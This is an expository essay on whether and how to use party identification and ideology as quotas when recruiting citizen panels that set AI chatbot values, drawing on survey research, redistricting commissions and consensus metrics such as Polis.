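# Party and ideology as quotas for panels that shape AI values

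## Party, ideology and the recruitment of citizen panels

AI companies and researchers sometimes ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. One might invite 100 people to write rules about when a chatbot should refuse a request, how it should answer a question about abortion or gun control, and how far it should go along with a user's opinions. The recruiter will almost certainly count men and women, and will check age, education and region too. Should the recruiter also count Democrats and Republicans? Most recruiters stop at demographic traits, but some organisers of public deliberation also consider politics. America in One Room, a deliberative event, brought together a national sample balanced by party, and British organisers have occasionally chosen members by how they voted.

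Anyone who wants to go further has to decide what to count, because party and ideology sort people differently and each can be measured in more than one way.

### What a value panel produces

A value panel is a group of ordinary people whose judgments a developer uses to set or revise how an AI system should behave. The developer can use those judgments in several ways. Panel members may draft or vote on a constitution, a list of principles in plain language. During training, a model checks draft answers against the list and picks or rewrites them to fit, and the developer trains the chatbot on the results. A developer may instead add the panel's conclusions to its behavior specification, a published document that describes how its models should act. Staff then write training examples and tests from that document. Members may also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each.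 The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot.

A panel's make-up affects ratings more directly than it affects a constitution. Ratings go into the data as numbers, so if two thirds of the raters share a political outlook and everyone rates equally often, two thirds of the ratings come from that side, though the developer can correct for this afterwards. Panel members' views reach a constitution through discussion, voting and staff editing, any of which can weaken or strengthen the majority's influence.

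### From volunteers to a panel

Organisers cannot compel anyone to join a panel, so they work with volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual two stages. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool. A lottery then picks the panel from the pool. In Britain, organisers send 5,000 to 10,000 letters in the first stage, according to Involve, a charity that publishes standards for citizens' assemblies. Some groups accept more often than others. College graduates are one example, and a plain lottery within the pool would give them too many seats.

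One remedy is stratification, which divides the population into separate groups and draws a set number of people from each. *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes how NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, does this on a large scale with its standing panel of American households. A typical survey draws from 48 groups, formed by crossing three categories of race and ethnicity with four of age, two of education and two of sex, but not party. The method suits samples of a thousand or more. Adding a three-way party variable would create 144 groups, more than the number of seats on a panel of 100.

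Small panels therefore rely on quotas. A quota sets the number or range of seats for people with a given trait, usually one trait at a time. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), a paper on selection by lot, gives the example of a 100-person panel with exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Each member counts toward several quotas, so the recruiter is no longer drawing from separate groups. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that even deciding whether any panel can meet all the quotas is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, though software can usually handle the problem. Political quotas can also be met while leaving out some combinations of traits. If the quotas are 50 women, 50 men, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, a panel in which every Democrat is a woman and every Republican is a man meets them all. A recruiter who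 wants to ensure that Republican women are included has to set a quota for them.

After people have answered a survey, analysts can weight the results, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports that 5,535 of 9,895 respondents (56%) to a September 2019 survey were Democrats or leaned that way, and that weighting lowered their share to 52%. Party was one of about ten traits used in the weighting, so the figures don't show how much of the excess the demographic traits would have removed on their own. Weighting works for surveys and for ratings of chatbot answers, but it does much less for a panel that meets and argues, because it can't add the objections that absent people would have raised.

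Quotas can reduce some volunteers' chances of being selected. If a panel of 100 is drawn by plain lottery from 400 volunteers, 80 of them Republicans, everyone has a one in four chance. If the recruiter reserves 40 seats for Republicans, each Republican's chance rises to one in two, and everyone else's falls to less than one in five. Flanigan and colleagues examined ten real panels and found that the older selection software treated some volunteers far worse than the quotas required. In the largest case, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but the lowest was at most 0.03%. Their own algorithm, which raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, lifted it to 2.6%. Adding a party quota can only rule out panels that would otherwise be allowed, so it may reduce the highest achievable minimum but cannot increase it. Before adding one, the recruiter needs a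 reason to think that the pool is politically skewed or that chance alone might produce a skewed panel.

There is some evidence that panels skew politically. NORC follows up a sample of the households that ignore its first approach, offering better incentives and visiting in person, and the people it recruits this way are more conservative than those who join at once. In its 2019 recruitment, it deliberately sampled more conservatives, using commercial data to guess who they were. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that organisers of citizens' assemblies have seldom selected on political views, and that political imbalance has followed. The study's own panel, recruited in the Manchester area, was selected on factors including political views, age, ethnicity and concern about climate change. Involve's standard makes demographic selection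 essential and selection on attitudes desirable where relevant. For the 2017 assembly on Brexit, organisers matched the panel to the referendum result, with 52% Leave voters and 48% Remain.

### Measuring party

Party identification is the party a person says they belong or feel closest to. The standard measure in the United States is a question that the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey series, has asked voters since 1952. *Clarification of "apolitical" codes in the party identification summary variable* (DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues, 2009) gives its wording and history. Interviewers ask, "do you usually think of yourself as a Republican, Democrat, independent, or what?" They then ask those who name a party whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and ask everyone else, "Do you think of yourself as closer to the Republican or Democratic party?"

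The answers combine into a seven-point scale:

| Code | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong Democrat |
| 1 | Not very strong Democrat |
| 2 | Independent, closer to Democrats |
| 3 | Independent, closer to neither |
| 4 | Independent, closer to Republicans |
| 5 | Not very strong Republican |
| 6 | Strong Republican |

Supporters of minor parties and people with no interest in politics fall outside the scale. The second group is only 1 or 2% of respondents in most years, but a recruiter still has to decide whether they can serve on the panel.

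People at codes 2 and 4 are leaners, and they cause most of the practical difficulty. In the 1952 survey, 299 of the 402 respondents in the three independent categories leaned toward a party. The polling company YouGov uses nearly the same questions today and finds that about half of its independents, including those who answer "other" or "not sure", are leaners. On most issues, it finds, leaners think and behave almost exactly like members of the party they lean toward. For example, 92% of Democratic leaners strongly disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 93% of strong Democrats and 71% of not very strong ones. Republican leaners resembled not very strong Republicans. Each group of leaners in that poll probably had little more than a hundred people. Presidential approval is also about as partisan as a question can get, so the resemblance may be weaker on rules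 for a chatbot.

Even so, a recruiter who asks only the first question could end up with a lopsided panel. If independents hold 30 of the panel's 100 seats, Democratic leaners could fill 20 of them and Republican leaners two, and the panel would tilt heavily toward Democrats while still meeting its quotas. The follow-up question takes a few seconds and prevents this, provided the recruiter sets quotas on the answer.

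Party identification differs from party registration. The American parties have no dues-paying members, as YouGov points out, so being a Democrat is mostly a matter of seeing oneself as one. Registration is an administrative record that a recruiter can check, whereas identification rests on the volunteer's word. But only some states ask voters to give a party when they register, and a person may keep an old registration for decades or choose one to vote in a particular primary. Commercial data firms also sell estimates of partisanship for people whose party doesn't appear in any public record. NORC uses these estimates, along with the firms' party data, to adjust for households that don't respond, but not to pick people for individual surveys.

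Past vote records an act, often a choice between two candidates the voter disliked, and for people who stayed home it shows only that they didn't vote. But organisers can match it to official totals. Involve insists that organisers who select on attitudes must already know the proportions in the population, from election results or robust surveys. YouGov treats past presidential vote, voter registration status and party identification as separate measures and weights its samples to all three at once. Pew also had separate targets for party and voter registration.

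### Measuring ideology

Ideology is a person's place on a left-right scale, or in American terms a liberal-conservative one. Researchers can measure symbolic ideology by asking people to place themselves on the scale, which in the standard ANES question has seven points from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They can measure operational ideology by asking about a series of issues, such as school spending, taxes and abortion, scoring each answer as liberal or conservative, and averaging the scores. For a large part of the public, the two measures do not match.

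*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gave the classic evidence on how far the public thinks in ideological terms. In 1956 interviewers let a national sample talk freely about the parties and candidates, and Converse sorted the transcripts by the standards people used to judge them. About 2.5% relied on an abstract standard such as the liberal-conservative scale, and another 9% mentioned such a standard without depending on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by which social groups they helped or hurt. In 1960 interviewers asked the same people directly about the words "liberal" and "conservative", and 37% could attach no meaning to them. One respondent called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he thought private business should handle electric power and housing.

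Those interviews are more than sixty years old. The parties have since sorted along ideological lines, and voters can very likely learn more from the labels now, but the mismatch between labels and views persists. Ellis and Stimson (2012) report in *Conflicted Conservatism* that roughly one in three self-described conservatives hold liberal views on both economic and cultural matters, while almost nobody combines the liberal label with conservative views. If people simply did not know what the words meant, mismatches would be about equally common in both directions. In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith compared people's positions on 14 issues with the labels they gave those positions. They found the same conflict in over 30% of Americans, most often on education and welfare spending.

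A recruiter who wants the panel to mirror the country's ideology would seat more liberals than conservatives if ideology is measured by policy views, and more conservatives than liberals if it is measured by the label people choose. Political Wire's *Many Conservatives Are Actually Liberals* (2014) summarises Ellis and Stimson's record of answers to 7,000 survey questions on whether government should do more, less or the same. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones in nearly every year since 1956, though more Americans consistently called themselves conservative than liberal. The conservative label also covers people who vote differently. *The Multiple Meanings of "Conservative"* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes an earlier paper by the same two scholars. In that paper, those with conservative views across the board were heavily Republican, while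 those whose conservatism was mainly moral gave George W. Bush 65% of their votes in 2000.

Kinder and Kalmoe, in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017), argue that Converse's verdict applies nearly as well to the present public as to that of the 1950s. In his review *are Americans 'innocent of ideology'?*, the political theorist Peter Levine sets out their main evidence. Between 1972 and 2012, people's opinions on different issues correlated at an average of only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Party predicted votes much better than ideology did, and conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans kept voting for their parties. Levine fairly objects that surveys of this kind cover the issues on which the two parties compete and can miss convictions organised around religion or race. Views on how a machine should talk to people could easily be among those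 the surveys miss.

In *Self-reported political ideology*, Yeung and Quek (2024) tested how the labels "liberal" and "conservative" affect survey answers. In March 2022, they randomly assigned 3,828 Americans to one of three questions. The first was the standard ANES ideology question, and the second added textbook definitions of liberal and conservative. The third kept the definitions but removed the two words, so respondents placed themselves between an active government and traditional values with as little government intervention as possible. Ideology and party identification correlated at 0.58 with the standard question. Adding definitions barely changed the correlation (0.56), but removing the labels cut it to 0.26. Without the labels, the share of Republicans on the conservative side of the scale fell from 71% to 49%, and the share of Democrats on the liberal side fell from 53% to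 40%.

Many people seem to pick the ideological label that goes with their party. The conservative end of the label-free question joins two ideas, so someone who wants both traditional values and generous public spending has no natural place on it. A good scale built from many issues might track party better than 0.26 suggests. Still, a recruiter who adds the standard ideology question to a party quota is, to a considerable extent, counting party twice.

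### Whether party identification holds still

A recruiter can base a gender quota on census figures and expect the figures to last. Party figures may be less stable, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much they move. *Macropartisanship* (MacKuen, Erikson and Stimson, 1989) studied the national balance of party identification, which earlier scholars had mostly looked at every two years and taken to be almost constant. Quarterly figures showed that the balance moved substantially, shifting with people's evaluations of the economy and their approval of the president.

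Green, Palmquist and Schickler (1998), in *Macropartisanship: A Replication and Critique*, repeated the analysis with a larger collection of Gallup and CBS/New York Times surveys. They still found effects of consumer sentiment and presidential popularity, but these were two to three times smaller than the original estimates. They argue that party identification is a lasting attachment that the news changes only a little. Later data support their view. *Macropartisanship Revisited* (2023) extends the series to 2021 and finds that the effect of consumer sentiment is no longer distinguishable from zero and changes due to presidential approval fade faster than they once did.

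These studies measure national totals, which can stay the same while individuals change in offsetting directions. Converse found that among people interviewed in both 1958 and 1960, party identification was far more stable than opinions on any issue in the survey. On the most ideological issue, whether government or private business should provide housing and power, answers over three interviews fitted a model in which fewer than one person in five had a fixed opinion and everybody else answered as though flipping a coin. Ideological labels are less stable than party identification but more stable than issue opinions. Kinder and Kalmoe (2009), in *The Nature of Ideological Identification in Mass Publics Part II*, found only modest stability in people's self-descriptions between early adulthood and late middle age.

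The dispute matters for quotas. If party is a stable identity, the recruiter can take a target from last year's surveys, screen volunteers in March and trust that they will be in the same cells in June. If people revise their party in response to events, the target goes out of date and, worse, filling seats by party can bias the panel. For example, if the president picks a public fight with an AI company after the screening, some Republicans who side with the company might start calling themselves independents. A recruiter who then tops up the Republican seats will find people who agree with the president about AI, and so will have selected members by the opinion the panel is meant to supply.

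YouGov weights respondents by the party they named around the November 2024 election and matches them to the estimated national distribution at that date, so later events cannot move anyone from one group to another. Recruiters can do the same by using the party that volunteers named before they knew the panel's subject. Panels that run for months need such a rule most because members leave, and the energy panel in Manchester had to recruit seven replacements partway through. With that precaution, party identification looks stable enough to serve as a quota for the lifetime of any ordinary panel, though a single opinion on an unfamiliar subject probably is not.

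### Two volunteers

Two hypothetical people in the pool for the chatbot panel, Ruth and David, both call themselves conservative. Ruth is a Democrat who uses the word to describe her church and family life. She wants more public money for schools and hospitals, and she thinks a chatbot should be willing to voice any lawful opinion, however offensive. David is a Republican who wants lower taxes and thinks a chatbot should refuse to write insults aimed at religious or ethnic groups. The designer of the issue scale might score support for limits on hateful speech as liberal.

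| What the recruiter measures | Ruth | David |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification | Democrat | Republican |
| Self-placed ideology | Conservative | Conservative |
| Issue scale: taxes and spending | Liberal | Conservative |
| Issue scale: limits on hateful speech | Conservative | Liberal |

A party quota puts Ruth and David on opposite sides. Under a quota on ideological labels, they compete for the same conservative seats, and if both get in, the recruiter will believe the panel has two conservatives who agree. A quota on views about speech makes them opposites again, but with their sides reversed. Which side each falls on in that last case depends on how the designer scores the views. In an older sense of "liberal", the liberal position is to let people say what they like, and under that scoring Ruth and David would swap cells without either changing their mind.

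Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans are not rare. In Yeung and Quek's survey, 13% of Democrats placed themselves on the conservative side of the standard question and 7% of Republicans placed themselves on the liberal side. When the question omitted the ideological labels, the figures were 22% and 18%. A panel with 40 seats for each party would have about five conservative Democrats and three liberal Republicans by the standard question, and about nine and seven by the question without labels.

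For rules about what a chatbot may say, the speech scale is the most relevant measure. It is also the hardest to use, since there may be no reliable national figure to match and many volunteers will have only just formed their opinion. Party is stable and has good benchmarks, which makes it an attractive proxy for the relevant opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested party as a proxy for concern about climate change in Britain. They drew 250 panels of 40 people from 1,151 survey respondents under each of several selection rules, then measured how far each panel's spread of climate concern was from that of the whole pool. With demographic quotas, the average panel had the equivalent of 3.8 seats in the wrong place. Adding party quotas reduced this only to 3.6, although party and climate concern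 were moderately related. Quotas on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

The test slightly disadvantages the party quota because Kalayci and colleagues compared each panel with the same pool they drew it from. A purely random draw did about as well as the demographic quotas, so the party quota could reduce only chance variation. Real volunteers may lean to one side from the start, in which case a party quota could also correct that bias. How much the quota then helps on a question about chatbots depends on how closely opinion on that question follows party.

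## Three meanings of political balance

A recruiter who counts party must also decide what makes a panel balanced, which can mean three things. Parity gives the main parties equal numbers of seats, whatever their share of the population. Proportional balance gives each political group seats in line with its share. Cross-group agreement is a decision rule under which the panel adopts a proposal only if every opinion group, however small, supports it.

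In a state where 70% of adults belong to one party and 30% to the other, a panel with 70 members from the larger party and 30 from the smaller would be exactly proportional. Parity would require moving 20 seats from the larger party to the smaller. Cross-group agreement can't be judged until the panel votes. The table shows how three proposals would fare if panel members voted as their parties do statewide.

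| Support in larger party | Support in smaller party | Proportional panel (70 and 30 seats) | Parity panel (50 and 50 seats) | Majority needed in each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Passes with 59 votes | Fails with 45 votes | Fails |
| 30% | 90% | Fails with 48 votes | Passes with 60 votes | Fails |
| 60% | 60% | Passes with 60 votes | Passes with 60 votes | Passes |

Parity stops the larger party from imposing a rule that almost everyone in the smaller party rejects. It also lets the smaller party, with some votes from the larger one, pass a proposal that most of the state opposes.

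### Equal seats

In the United States, parity is common on redistricting commissions, which some states use to redraw electoral districts after the census every ten years. Whoever draws the lines can pack the other party's voters into a few districts and win most of the rest. According to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Proposal 2, Independent Redistricting Commission Initiative (2018)*, Michigan's legislature used to draw the lines by simple majority, subject to the governor's veto. Republicans held both chambers and the governor's office when the legislature last drew congressional districts, in 2011. In 2018 voters gave the job to a commission of 13 citizens, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who affiliate with neither party.

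Under the selection procedure in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*, any qualified voter may apply, and the secretary of state also mails applications to 10,000 randomly chosen voters. Applicants state under oath which major party they affiliate with, or that they affiliate with neither. The secretary of state then draws 60 names from each party's applicants and 80 from the rest, weighting the draw so that the pools resemble the state in geography and demographics. Half of each pool normally comes from people who answered the mailing, which limits the influence of those who applied on their own initiative. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike up to five names, and a final random draw picks the commissioners from the remaining names. More than 9,000 people applied for the first commission, according to WKAR's *Michigan Selects Commissioners To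 Redraw Voting Lines* (2020).

The lottery matters as much as the quota because it keeps party leaders from filling each party's four seats with loyalists. Michigan's leaders can remove at most 20 of the 200 people in the pools and cannot add anyone. The five unaffiliated seats are the weak point because the oath does not cover leanings, so people in those seats who lean toward one party could help it outvote the other.

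Michigan prevents that by requiring a map to win a majority of the 13 commissioners, including at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two unaffiliated members. The commission adopted its congressional map in December 2021 by eight votes to five, with support from exactly two Democrats, two Republicans and four unaffiliated members, according to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in Michigan after the 2020 census*. If either Democrat had switched, the map would have failed despite keeping a seven-vote majority. Michigan therefore combines parity in seats with a requirement for cross-group agreement in votes.

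California is stricter about who counts as a party member and leaves less to chance. Under the rules in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019), the 14 seats go to five voters registered with the largest party, five with the second largest and four with neither. Each member must have kept the same registration for at least five years, so nobody can switch party to get a seat. In the process described in Justia's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021), three auditors, one from each category, pick the 60 applicants they consider best qualified, 20 per category. Legislative leaders may remove up to eight applicants from each category. A lottery then draws eight commissioners, who choose the other six with diversity and relevant skills in mind. A map needs nine votes, including at least three from each category, so any two of the four members outside the main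 parties can block it.

If each side can block a map, the state also needs a way to break deadlock. In California the state supreme court appoints experts to draw the districts. In Michigan each commissioner may submit a plan, and all the commissioners rank the plans, which earn points by rank. The commission adopts the highest-scoring plan that at least two commissioners from outside the submitter's group ranked in their top half. If no plan qualifies, the secretary of state picks one at random, so a party that refuses every compromise risks getting its opponents' map. An older Michigan commission, created by the 1963 constitution, had four Democrats, four Republicans and no neutral seats, according to Downtown Publications (2019). It could not reach a majority unless a member voted with the other party.

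Equal seats for the two parties suit redistricting because either party could draw maps that favor it for a decade. Proportional seats would give the larger party a majority on the body that draws the districts both parties compete in, which is close to the arrangement Michigan's voters had just abolished. Some questions for a value panel are similar, such as how a chatbot should describe election candidates or answer a user who asks which party to vote for. The case for equal seats is weaker for a rule about how much medical detail to give, because neither party has much to gain from controlling it.

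Opponents have challenged party-based seats in court, but voters can also take away a commission's power. Proposition 50 replaced the California commission's congressional districts with ones drawn by the legislature, as *California Citizens Redistricting Commission* notes, and the commission will draw them again only after the 2030 census. An AI developer has similar power over a panel if it can rewrite the panel's principles afterwards, however carefully it has divided the seats.

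### Seats in line with the population

Proportional balance is the more natural aim for a panel meant to resemble the public. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) is based on interviews with more than 13,000 American adults during 2025. Pew Research Center's *Political party affiliation among U.S. adults* gives 2026 figures from the center's own survey, which ran from January 30 to June 18. Some rows in the table don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

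| Source and method | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup 2025, leaners counted as independents | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Gallup 2025, leaners counted with their party | 47% | 42% | 10% |
| Pew 2026, leaners counted as independents | 29% | 28% | 44% |
| Pew 2026, leaners counted with their party | 47% | 43% | 10% |

On a panel of 100 Americans, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of that party cuts the number of seats for people in neither party from about 45 to 10. The choice between parity and proportional balance matters far less. If 10 seats go to people who lean neither way, parity gives each party 45, and proportional balance gives Democrats 47 and Republicans 42 or 43. That difference is smaller than the error in a purely random draw of 100 people, which would typically miss the Democratic share by about four seats. A recruiter for a national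 American panel should therefore first decide how to count leaners. In a state or country where one side is much larger, the choice between parity and proportional balance becomes important.

Counting leaners makes the target less stable. In the last quarter of 2024, Gallup had Republicans four points ahead with leaners included. ABC News (2026) reported from Gallup's data that Democrats led by 49% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026. That 14-point swing in five quarters came mostly from independents. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who lean Republican fell by three points and the share who lean Democratic rose by three, while the shares who name each party outright each fell by only one point. Political scientists describe party attachment as lasting, but this applies mainly to people who answer the first question with a party. Leaners are more easily put off by an unpopular president.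 For a recruiter who includes them, an annual average is therefore a safer basis for the target than the latest quarter.

A panel balanced by party can still be unbalanced by ideology. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 77% of Republicans call themselves conservative and 2% liberal, while 59% of Democrats call themselves liberal and 8% conservative. At those rates, a panel of 50 people who identify as Democrats and 50 who identify as Republicans, with no leaners, would have roughly 42 conservatives, 30 liberals and 26 moderates. The national figures are 35% conservative, 33% moderate and 28% liberal, so the panel would have too few moderates, and its conservatives would outnumber its liberals by about 12.

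Parity is hard to define where there are several parties, because it is unclear whether a party with 5% of the vote should get as many panel seats as one with 40%. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which met from October 2019 to December 2020 to discuss the country's future, aimed instead to broadly reflect the adult population. According to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, interviewers visited randomly selected households in each of the eight parliamentary regions and worked to quotas for geography, age, gender, ethnic group, education, disability and "attitudes".

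OIDP's *The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* is more specific about the attitudes, listing voting intention for the Scottish Parliament together with the 2016 referendum on the European Union and the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence. The parliamentary measure concerned how people planned to vote, although the assembly is sometimes said to have selected on past votes. Using three measures was sensible because a Scot who opposed independence in 2014 could have been on either side about Europe two years later, so a quota on one question would not have guaranteed balance on the other. The recruiters selected 120 people for an assembly that had 104 members. Losses on that scale can upset a political quota if more people drop out on one side than on the other.

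### Panels for users in many countries

American party labels don't work for a panel meant to represent a chatbot's users worldwide. Voters in Brazil or Kenya are neither Democrats nor Republicans, so quotas for those two groups would be quotas for Americans. Recruiters could use each country's own parties, as in Scotland, but each country would have too few seats for this to be practical. If 100 seats are split evenly among 20 countries, each country gets five, and many countries have more than five parties.

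Recruiters can avoid part of the problem by asking everyone to place themselves on a scale from left to right. This doesn't require a list of parties for each country, which helps where parties form and dissolve quickly. If the answers show that all the volunteers from one country come from the same end of its politics, recruiters can look for people with other views.

Left-right self-placement is not comparable across countries, however. Someone who wants the state to pay for hospitals might call herself a centrist in one country and a left-winger in another. If a recruiter pooled all the answers and drew equal numbers from left and right, most of the left-wing seats could go to countries where "left" is a popular label. It is safer to set quotas within each country, from that country's own distribution of answers. Even then, the scale can miss conflicts over religion, ethnicity or independence.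 A Scottish panel spread perfectly from left to right could still consist almost entirely of people who want to stay in the United Kingdom. The recruiter also has to find a good survey in every country, because election results don't show how many people place themselves at each point on the scale.

### Agreement across groups

Even when seats are allocated proportionally, a majority can ignore a minority. Members of the Scottish assembly made 60 recommendations, and 58 of them had more than 75% support. That support may well have reflected consensus, but a recommendation can reach 76% even if every member of a camp with 24% of the seats opposes it.

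A formula used on Polis, an online platform, makes such a result score badly. Polis participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out a measure called group-aware consensus, or GAC. For a statement s and a set of opinion groups G,

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), with the product taken over every group g in G.

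P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, roughly the share of the group's votes on s that are "agree". The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two groups are the same size. A statement supported by 90% of one and 50% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a statement supported by 70% of each scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both have average support of 70%, so an ordinary count would rank them equally, but the formula ranks the more evenly supported one higher.

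The advantage is small, and strong support in one group can cancel it. A statement with 100% and 50% support scores 0.50 and overtakes the one with 70% in both groups. The formula only ranks statements, so organisers who want a rule for adopting them must also choose a cutoff. Because no group's support can exceed 100%, the score is never higher than the lowest group's support. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore guarantees at least 70% support in every group. The same cutoff is harder to reach with more groups. With five, 70% support in each gives a score of only 0.17.

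When few people have voted on a statement, the shares are unreliable. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page on this measure by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, recommends adding one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes. If nine of ten voters agree, the estimate becomes 10/12, or 83%, and a group that has not voted counts as 50%.

The formula ignores the size of the groups, so it can favor a statement that most of the larger group doesn't approve of. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve. If approval is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36. If all 30 in the smaller group approve and only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43. For a fixed number of supporters, the product is highest when equal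 numbers come from each group. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group as the score, so the statement with 60% approval in both groups scores higher, 0.60 to 0.43. A developer that wants a majority in every group should use the lowest rate or set a high cutoff for the product.

Opinion groups on Polis don't have to match parties. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines them as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The software fills in missing votes with averages, places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into clusters. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found two groups this way when they used the formula to choose principles for a chatbot. If Ruth and David from the previous section voted on statements about offensive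 speech, Ruth, a Democrat, might land in a cluster with many Republicans, and David, a Republican, in the other.

Groups of this kind reflect how people disagree on the issue at hand, which is usually what a developer wants to know, but they can also hide a gap between the parties. For example, suppose two clusters are each half Democratic and half Republican, and in both, 95% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a statement. Support is 70% in each cluster, so the score is 0.49, the same as if 70% of each party supported the statement. With the parties themselves as the groups, the score would be 0.43. A recruiter who has recorded participants' party can calculate both scores. Remesh usually works with groups that organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

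The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can change a good deal when the software draws the clusters differently. Blair and colleagues propose dropping the single set of groups. To score a statement, they split the participants by whether they approve each of the other statements, measure support for the scored statement on both sides of each split, and average the results. In one version, a statement scores well when many pairs of its supporters disagree on other statements. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, their rankings were more robust to missing votes than Polis's. A party divide affects the score to the extent that it shows up in votes on other statements.

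Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related rule. Contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only when enough people with differing points of view have rated it helpful. The software infers those points of view from patterns in the ratings and does not ask about party. It places contributors along a scale, whereas Polis sorts them into groups, but on both platforms support from a large majority on one side is not enough.

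Requiring cross-group agreement leaves many questions unanswered. Columbia Journalism Review examined almost two million notes on X and found that the vast majority never appear, because raters who disagree on the issue do not reach a consensus. Without a note, the post simply stays as it was, but a chatbot still has to answer questions about abortion when a value panel cannot agree on how it should discuss the subject, so it follows the developer's existing policy. The most divisive subjects are then left to company staff unless the organisers provide a fallback, as Michigan does for its maps.

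### When one camp is barely present

Polis and Community Notes change how votes count, but neither can supply the votes of people who are missing. If a chatbot panel has 95 members from one camp and five from the other, Polis may not identify the five as a separate group. If the 95 disagree sharply among themselves, it may divide the panel along that line and place the five in whichever cluster is nearer. A statement that all five reject can then score almost as well as if they had not taken part. On X, if nearly all the raters of a note came from one side of politics, the differing points of view would be differences within that side.

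If the software does identify the five as a group, it estimates their camp's opinion from only five votes. If the camp is evenly split on a statement in the general population, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the five agree with it, which would make the camp appear to support it strongly. With 30 members from that camp, the chance of 80% agreement by luck is below one in a thousand. The number of members also affects what the panel votes on. Where participants write the statements themselves, five people will write few, and the panel can't score a proposal that nobody submits.

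Cross-group agreement therefore depends on recruitment. Proportional quotas will provide enough members of the missing camp if it makes up 30% of the population, but not if it makes up 5%. For such a small camp's agreement to be meaningful, organisers have to give it a larger share of the seats than its share of the population.

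## Arguments for and against reserving seats by politics

Reserving seats for one political camp lowers the chance that volunteers from other camps will be selected, and they deserve a reason. The recruiter might argue that every camp should have a fair influence on political questions, that rules last longer when every camp has helped write them, or that opponents catch one another's mistakes. These arguments support different numbers of seats, and each has at least one weak premise.

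### Fair influence

The argument from fair influence has three premises. The first is that some of an AI system's defaults, meaning what it does when a user gives no special instructions, involve questions on which political camps disagree. The second is that the people who set such defaults should include members of the main camps. The third is that quotas for age, gender and education don't reliably bring those members in. If all three are true, the recruiter should reserve seats by politics.

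A chatbot's summary of the abortion debate is plainly political, but a panel that deals only with the layout of recipes needs no political quota. Topics can become political quickly. In January 2020 few Americans would have called advice on face masks political, but by that summer it was. An organiser who recruits one panel for a broad agenda can't know which items will later divide the parties, so the premise that the panel will handle political questions holds even if most of its work is uncontroversial.

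People are more likely to dispute that political camps have any claim to seats. Parties are organizations that compete for office, with leaders, donors and lawyers. Women and ethnic minorities seem to have a better claim, because they share experiences they did not choose and because institutions long excluded them.

Seats reserved by party go to people who identify with a party, not to the party itself. *Anthony Daunt v. Jocelyn Benson* (2020), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit on Michigan's redistricting commission, makes this distinction. The Michigan Republican Party had complained that anyone could apply for a Republican seat without its approval. The judges replied that ticking a box to affiliate with the Republican Party did not make applicants the state party's nominees. They also noted that the state party wanted courts to review party-balanced bodies strictly,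 while the national party had asked for lenient review in a similar case. They found it unclear why the state party should decide who counts as a Republican.

Reserving seats for Republicans but not for jazz fans needs a justification. One defense of partisanship is that people who join others behind a program for the whole country have to fit their views together and justify them to those who reject them, which is good preparation for writing general rules. But this describes activists better than ordinary voters. Most of the people Converse studied in the 1950s judged parties without any such program in mind. A simpler argument is that supporters of different parties will live under the same AI defaults but want different ones, while jazz fans and other people mostly don't disagree about them. That is enough to justify party quotas where the disagreement follows party.

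Another objection is that every camp's views should count, but its members don't have to sit on the panel. A Democrat can state the case against gun control, much as a lawyer can argue for a client. In *Fairly Balanced*, a study of US government advisory committees, Brown (2008) separates the representation of interests from the representation of perspectives, citing Hanna Pitkin on the first and Anne Phillips, Iris Marion Young and Jane Mansbridge on the second. An interest is usually a specific goal, which a delegate can pursue for someone else. A perspective is a set of questions and concerns that comes from shared experience, such as unemployment or pregnancy, or from shared training. The case for including particular people is stronger for perspectives, because an outsider may not know what to ask. Party looks more like a set of goals. If so, organisers could invite an advocate from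 each side to address the panel and still fill the seats by lottery.

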